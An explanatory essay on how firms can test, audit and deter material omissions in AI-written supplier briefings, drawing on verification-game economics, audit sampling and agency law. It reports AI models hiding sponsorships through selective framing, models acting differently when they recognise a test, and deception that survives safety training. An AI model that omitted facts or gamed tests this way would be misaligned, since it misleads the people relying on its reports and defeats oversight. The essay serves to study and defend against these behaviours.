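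Someone also has to check the checker. A firm can do this without an endless chain of checkers by testing the checker on cases where the firm already knows the answer. Staff take a supplier file and an accurate briefing, delete one important fact from the briefing, and see whether the checker flags the omission. They also run the complete briefing to see whether the checker correctly flags nothing. Karkehabadi and colleagues built their 80 pairs of summaries this way. The method also avoids the problem Lin and colleagues faced, because staff know what is missing without reading the whole record.

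A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of omissions a checker finds. If it finds 16 of 20 planted omissions, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The planted omissions should also cover different subjects, since a checker that reliably finds missing prices may still overlook missing safety audits. Deleting a sentence from a good briefing may create a more obvious gap than a system leaves when it writes the briefing without that fact, so the checker could find a smaller share of real omissions than the test suggests.

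At ten minutes each, preparing 100 test cases would take a specialist about 17 hours. The firm would have to repeat the test with fresh cases whenever it changed the checker or the reporting system, and it might want an outside auditor to run some of the tests. But testing takes the same amount of time whether the checker reads 200 briefings a day or 2,000, and it uses none of the executive's half-hour.

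## Can checking a few reports keep the rest honest?

A firm can test its checker on 100 cases, no matter how many briefings the checker reads each day. Perhaps people could also check a few of the reports themselves in order to trust the rest. Economists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which someone can check only one fact before making a decision.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe a speaker who wants a request approved whatever the facts are. The speaker knows two facts, and the listener has time to check only one. For example, a job applicant describes work for two former employers, and the prospective employer has time to interview only one of the two.

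Suppose the two facts in the supplier case are a delivery score and a safety score, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The executive should renew the contract if the scores add up to at least 1, but the AI system writing the briefing aims for renewal whatever the scores are.

With no check, the system will claim that every supplier deserves renewal. Only half of them do, so the executive is wrong half the time.

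Suppose the executive decides in advance to check delivery, and renews if the score is at least 1/2. Renewing a supplier with a delivery score of 0.7 is a mistake if its safety score is below 0.3, so the chance of a mistake is 30%. That chance is 50% for a supplier with a delivery score of exactly 1/2 and falls to zero at either end of the scale, so the average is 1/4.

The executive can do better by letting the system choose which score to show, and renewing only if that score is at least t. For any t between 1/2 and 1,

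chance of a mistake = (1 − t)² + (2t − 1)² ÷ 2

The first term covers suppliers with one score above t and another so low that the executive should have refused to renew. The second covers suppliers who deserved renewal but whose two middling scores were both below t. The total is smallest at t = 2/3, where it is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. At t = 1/2 it would be 1/4, no better than choosing the score in advance. The executive has to set a higher standard because the system always shows the better score.

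| Rule | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| No check | 1/2 |
| Executive picks the score in advance and requires at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| System states both scores, and executive checks one at random | 1/4 |
| System picks the score and has to show at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

No rule with a single check can bring the chance of a mistake below 1/6 here. For example, one supplier might have good scores for delivery and safety, while two others each match it on one score but are bad enough on the other to deserve a refusal. If the executive would approve the good supplier after checking delivery, the system can make the same claims about the bad supplier with the same delivery score and get it approved too. If the executive checks safety instead, the system can get the other bad supplier approved in the same way. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the chances of a mistake about three such suppliers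 always add up to at least 1.

Checking at random helps in other cases. Suppose there are three facts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and renewal is right if at least two are good. Under the best rule, the system names two facts as good, and the executive checks one of them at random and renews if that fact is good. A supplier with only one good fact is then renewed half the time, so the executive is wrong in 3/16 of cases (about 19%). If the system could predict which fact the executive would check, the best rule would be wrong in 1/4 of cases.

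### When one random check reveals everything

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) found that a single check can sometimes reveal all the facts. In its main example, a firm wants to know a programmer's total skill in maths and coding but can test only one of the two. The programmer wants the firm's estimate of the total to be as high as possible.

The firm asks the programmer what fraction of their total score comes from maths, and uses the answer as the chance of giving the maths test. Suppose the true scores are 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding, a total of 0.8. An honest programmer answers "three-quarters". If the firm gives the maths test, it sees 0.6 and divides by 3/4 to get 0.8. If it gives the coding test, it sees 0.2 and divides by 1/4, which also gives 0.8.

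Now suppose the programmer claims to be equally good at both. Half the time the firm tests maths, sees 0.6 and believes the total is 1.2. The other half it tests coding, sees 0.2 and believes the total is 0.4. The average is still 0.8, so the programmer gains nothing by lying. The firm doesn't need to know how common each skill is among applicants.

Carroll and Egorov also show when this fails. With two facts, one check can reveal everything only if

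value of looking good on both ≤ value of looking good on the first alone + value of looking good on the second alone

The programmer meets this condition because each skill is useful without the other. But suppose the firm would accept only suppliers that passed a safety audit and delivered on time. Looking good on only one of these would then be worth nothing. To stop the system from passing off a bad supplier as a good one, the executive would have to check both safety and delivery every time.

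Random checking is therefore least reliable for deal-breakers such as the failed safety audit. For these, the firm would do better to use a hard stop on every contract. It could also add a penalty for lying. The model doesn't allow for one, so the worst outcome for a liar is that the firm treats them as having no skill at all. If a lie has an even chance of getting through, any further penalty larger than the gain means that liars lose on average.

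### Who should choose what to check?

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) turned Glazer and Rubinstein's model into a card game for 192 people at the University of Nottingham. The sender saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. Accepting was right if the cards added up to at least 11, but the sender earned money from every acceptance. In one version the sender chose which card to show, and in the other the receiver chose.

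Senders admitted to having a bad hand less than 20% of the time. A sender with one high card usually told the truth about it and exaggerated the other.

| | Sender chose the card | Receiver chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the card with the higher value or claim, when the sender claimed a good hand | 96% | 65% |
| Receiver's decisions that were right | 76.7% | 78.2% (difference may be chance) |
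| Right decisions if the receiver had followed a simple rule | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Bad hands with one high card that receivers accepted | 68% | 44% |

The rule in the third row was to accept only if the sender claimed a good hand and the visible card was at least 7. When receivers chose the card, the rule was also to check the higher claim and reject the hand if that claim was false. Choosing the card made no clear difference to how often receivers were right. Consistently following a rule like this would have raised their share of right decisions by five to seven percentage points.

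The last row is most like the supplier case. A supplier with excellent deliveries and a failed safety audit resembles a bad hand with one high card, and such hands were accepted more often when the sender chose the evidence. Receivers who chose for themselves made more mistakes on other hands, which is why the overall results were so similar. An executive who fears a hidden deal-breaker more than a missed opportunity should therefore choose the evidence personally.

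These results depend on the reporter being able to foresee the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener does not have to commit to the best rule, because once the speaker responds to it, the listener has no reason to depart from it. But Burdea and colleagues point out that speakers and listeners can settle into many other stable habits, some of them worse for the listener. A firm that publishes its rule and sticks to it is less likely to end up with one of the worse ones.

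The check must also give a clear answer. It is easy to tell whether a card is a 7, but a safety record may be incomplete or open to interpretation. In the game, the sender also had to make a claim about both cards, so a check could prove a claim false. The supplier briefing omits safety, so the firm would first have to add a required field for the audit result.

Finally, the reporter has to care about the outcome. The senders in Nottingham wanted money, but it is much less clear what an AI system would respond to.

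### How many reports an auditor has to read

So far, the executive has made one check per decision, which still takes more time as reports multiply. An audit of a sample doesn't. If a share r of reports contain a material omission, and the auditor catches a share s of those they read, the chance of finding at least one omission in n randomly chosen reports is

1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

The table shows how many reports an auditor needs to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

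| Share of reports with a material omission | Auditor catches every omission | Auditor catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The total number of reports hardly affects these figures, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Checking 119 reports at six minutes each takes about 12 hours, whether the system writes 5,000 reports a year or 5 million.

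Even an executive working alone could do this. At five random checks a day, it would take 24 working days to read 119 briefings, and 4,800 would arrive in that time. If 5% had a material omission, there would be 240 bad briefings, and the executive would find about three of them. Checking a sample would show that the system could not be trusted, but the executive would already have acted on nearly all the bad briefings.

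Catching every omission might mean reading all 400 pages of records for each briefing. At a page a minute, 59 such checks would take about 390 hours. A reviewer who only wants to find out whether there is a problem at all could do 119 quick checks in far less time.

However, s varies with the kind of omission. An auditor who looks only at the purchasing files will never find a safety audit stored in another department's system. For that omission s is zero, so no sample is large enough to reveal it. An auditor should therefore spend some of the 390 hours checking a handful of briefings carefully, mainly to find out what the quick checks miss.

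A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an auditor who catches every omission reads 59 reports and finds none, the omission rate is probably below 5%, but nine of 200 daily briefings could still have omissions. If the auditor catches only half of omissions, the same result rules out only rates above about 10%.

### What would deter an omission?

Checking a few reports protects the others only if something happens after the auditor finds a problem. The firm could fix the system, or the prospect of being caught could discourage omissions in the first place. For deterrence to work,

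chance of detection × penalty > gain from the omission

Suppose a system writes 50,000 briefings a year for one company, and an auditor reads 119 of them and catches half of the omissions in those. Each omission then has about a 1 in 840 chance of being caught. If an omission earns the provider $10, perhaps because customers prefer short and cheerful reports, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed about $8,400 to make omissions unprofitable.

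The provider's position is different if its system regularly makes omissions. At a rate of 5%, the system would make 2,500 a year, worth $25,000 to the provider, and the auditor would almost certainly find at least one. A single penalty of just over $26,000 would make the omissions unprofitable. Losing one large customer could easily cost the provider more than that.

However, a fixed penalty gives a provider little reason to limit how often it omits information. If the omission rate rose from 5% to 10%, the chance of getting caught would rise only from 95% to 99.8%, while the gain would double. A penalty that grew with the number of omissions found would avoid this problem.

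The penalty has to fall on someone who wants to avoid it. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so neither fines nor prison would deter them. Developers could try to build systems that do, but Kolt warns that this might backfire, because a system that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom might resist being shut down.

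Training is the nearest equivalent to a penalty for the system itself. A developer can score a report lower when an auditor finds a material omission, which makes the model less likely to leave out similar facts. This doesn't depend on the system fearing a penalty. But the model learns only from the omissions that auditors find. If they catch missing prices but overlook missing safety audits, training may teach the model to include prices while it continues to leave out safety audits. The auditors' next sample would then make the reports seem more complete than they are.

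Many omissions also have nothing to do with motive. Kolt argues that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, whereas the usual rewards and penalties are meant for people who lack motivation. Penalties can't deter a system from leaving out the safety audit if it mistakenly ranked the audit as unimportant. But they can give the company that provides the system a reason to find and correct the mistake, which is why most of the pressure has to fall on companies.

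### Testing for omissions before release

A developer can test for omissions before anyone relies on the system. Testers write supplier files that each contain a known important fact, ask the system for a one-page briefing, and count how often the fact appears in the briefing. They don't need to read every file because they put the fact there, and software can usually check whether the briefing mentions it.

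Testers could learn more by making two versions of each of 100 supplier files, one in which the supplier passed a safety audit and one in which it failed. If the system reported 95 of the passes and only 70 of the failures, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The system would be reporting selectively, rather than just keeping its briefings short. A similar comparison could show whether it leaves out more when its own work has gone wrong, as the agents did when Guo and colleagues gave them files they couldn't open.

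Tests have already found this kind of slant in product recommendations. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They did this through omissions, biased framing and the choice of what to show, without explicit lies.

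A good result for a model doesn't guarantee good reports from every product built on it. Cheong and colleagues stress that a model's behavior depends on the company that trains it, the company that runs it, the developer who builds a product with it, and the user. Even if a model passed every test, a developer could instruct it to keep briefings positive. So someone has to test the finished product with the same instructions and access to records that it will have in use.

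Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A supplier file with an invented company, tidy records and one glaring safety failure may look quite unlike a real one. Kolt cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to deceive, and the deception persisted through safety training. This is a good reason not to rely only on tests before release, although it does not show that ordinary models have hidden habits of this kind.

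Auditors can avoid much of this problem by sampling real briefings after the system has delivered them. Nothing in the supplier's file can then reveal which briefing the auditor will read, so a system that behaves well only when it notices a test cannot single out the briefings that will be checked.

A firm can also look for omissions without reading any briefings. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study how to delegate decisions to an AI system that may not share its user's goals. One of their safeguards is to fix the share of people in each group who get a treatment, since overall rates are easier to audit than individual decisions. They don't discuss reports, but a firm could use totals in a similar way. If its register shows that 8% of suppliers failed their latest safety audit, then about 80 of 1,000 supplier briefings should mention a failure. A count of only 30 would suggest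 that some briefings are leaving failures out.

This comparison takes minutes and could run every week. It works only for facts that the firm already records elsewhere, and it can miss a targeted omission. Fudenberg and Liang's system still chooses who gets the treatment, and a reporting system could similarly mention nearly every failed audit except those of the largest suppliers. The firm could compare totals for large and small suppliers separately, but it can't do this for every possible group.

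### Duties of loyalty and candour

Human agents such as lawyers and brokers also know more than the people they work for, and the law has long dealt with this. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, says that agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit and make a reasonable effort to pass on material facts that they know or should know. Kolt adds that an agent must disclose any breach of these duties and show that the disclosure was sufficient.

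This last rule reduces the attention required of the principal. The executive doesn't need to have searched for the failed audit, because the agent must show that it disclosed enough. A human purchasing adviser who had read about the failure and left it out would likewise have to justify the omission.

An AI system can't simply take the adviser's place. The *Restatement* treats only people and organisations with legal capacity as agents, so any duty has to fall on a company. Kolt also notes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows". A log would help in the supplier case, since it might show that the system opened the audit file an hour before it wrote the briefing. Even if an executive has no time to read logs, they can be valuable evidence after something has gone wrong.

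Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that AI systems can't meet a duty of disclosure, because it requires them to examine their own reasoning. They also argue that the systems can't meet a duty of loyalty, because providers and developers shape them to serve other interests too. The loyalty argument is strong, because an executive usually can't see the instructions a developer has given the system and so can't tell whether they favour certain suppliers.

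Their argument about disclosure is weaker for cases like this one. The system can report a failed audit in a file it has opened without any insight into its own reasoning. A disclosure duty could be defined by the record. For example, the provider could be answerable if the system had access to a material fact and left it out. Insight into the system's reasoning would matter more if the executive wanted to know why it left the fact out.

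### When companies have to pay

If a provider had to pay for the harm caused by material omissions, it would have a reason to prevent them in every report, and the principal wouldn't have to act until something went wrong. But someone would still have to discover the omission and prove that it changed the decision.

Suppose an omission costs a firm $1 million, but only one firm in 20 finds out and wins compensation. The provider then pays $50,000 per omission on average, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. To change this, either damages must be much larger than the harm, or more omissions must be discovered, and audits help bring them to light.

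According to Cheong and colleagues, it is also hard to show who caused a particular omission, because many companies contribute to a system's behaviour and few leave evidence of what they contributed. They do not think the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs fits AI systems. They propose new rules for dividing responsibility among the companies, and technical records for tracing what happened.

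Until then, contracts can help. A large firm can refuse to buy a reporting system unless the provider accepts responsibility for material omissions and agrees to audits. A tenant whose AI summary left out a $500 charge for leaving early lacks that bargaining power, and suing over that amount would make little sense. Tenants would need a regulator or a way to combine their claims.

Liability could also make reports worse. A provider that is liable for omissions but not for wasting the reader's time has an incentive to include everything. The executive might get a 40-page briefing with the failed audit on page 31, which would protect the provider much better than the executive. A sensible duty would therefore cover how prominently a report presents material facts, as well as whether it includes them.

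### What an audit law would have to cover

Any law or bill that requires outside audits, including Illinois's SB 315, covers selective reporting only if it requires the auditor to look for it. Otherwise, an auditor might confirm that a developer had followed its own plan for preventing catastrophes, even while the developer's system left a failed safety audit out of one briefing in 20. A bad supply contract would not count as a catastrophe under most such plans.

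To cover the supplier briefing, the rules would have to require someone to measure omissions in reports like those users receive. They would also have to give the auditor the original records. Finally, they would need to set consequences for a bad result, such as a correction deadline and a repeat test, because, as Kolt observes, monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent or penalise them.

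Publishing the results would also help people who can't commission an audit. A tenant can't test a summary service, but could choose one with a measured omission rate of 1% over one with a rate of 8%, if the auditors had tested both on similar agreements.

### Auditors who are busy or dependent

Auditors also have limited attention, so relying on them may just move the problem from the executive to the auditor. Sampling partly addresses this, because an auditor can judge one system with 12 hours of quick checks, regardless of how many people use it.

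But this saving shrinks if there are many versions of the system. If the provider updates the model every month and repeats the audit each time, those 12 hours become about 140 a year. If 1,000 companies each give it their own instructions and connect it to their own records, each version may omit different things, and a single round of audits would take almost 12,000 hours. Auditors can sample the versions too, but they may then miss an omission that occurs at only one company.

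Auditing can also be monotonous. If 5% of reports have an omission and the auditor catches half of them, 39 checks out of 40 find nothing. Auditors could easily develop the kind of fatigue that doctors get from drug alerts. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for employees who check AI output, could show whether the auditors still catch half.

An auditor's dependence on the provider is harder to fix. An auditor that the provider chooses and pays may worry about losing the work after reporting a bad result. Even an auditor without that worry relies on the provider for access. Kolt writes that people outside the leading AI companies know little about how those companies design their systems and test them for safety.

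Advice about where to look can influence an audit as well. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, model a seller who wants a sale whatever the quality of the product, and a buyer who can inspect one feature. The seller can't prove anything but can suggest which features to inspect. Suppose only one of four features is good, and the buyer purchases if the inspected feature is good:

| What the buyer inspects | Chance of a sale |
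|---|---|
| Any of the four, at random | 25% |
| One of the two that the seller calls the best | 50% |
| The one that the seller calls the best | 100% |

The buyer in Ball and Gao's model understands what the seller is doing and allows for it, so on average the buyer never does worse than by inspecting at random. An auditor who forgot that the provider had suggested the records would not have this protection. A provider can steer an audit this way by offering a list of typical briefings, without refusing access to any file.

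The remedy is to take these choices away from the provider. Its customers or a regulator could appoint the auditor, pay the auditor from a shared fund, and draw the sample at random from a complete list of reports. The auditor could then get the supplier's safety record directly from the audit register. A large company can require most of this in a contract. Setting it up takes work, but almost none of that work has to take up the executive's half-hour.
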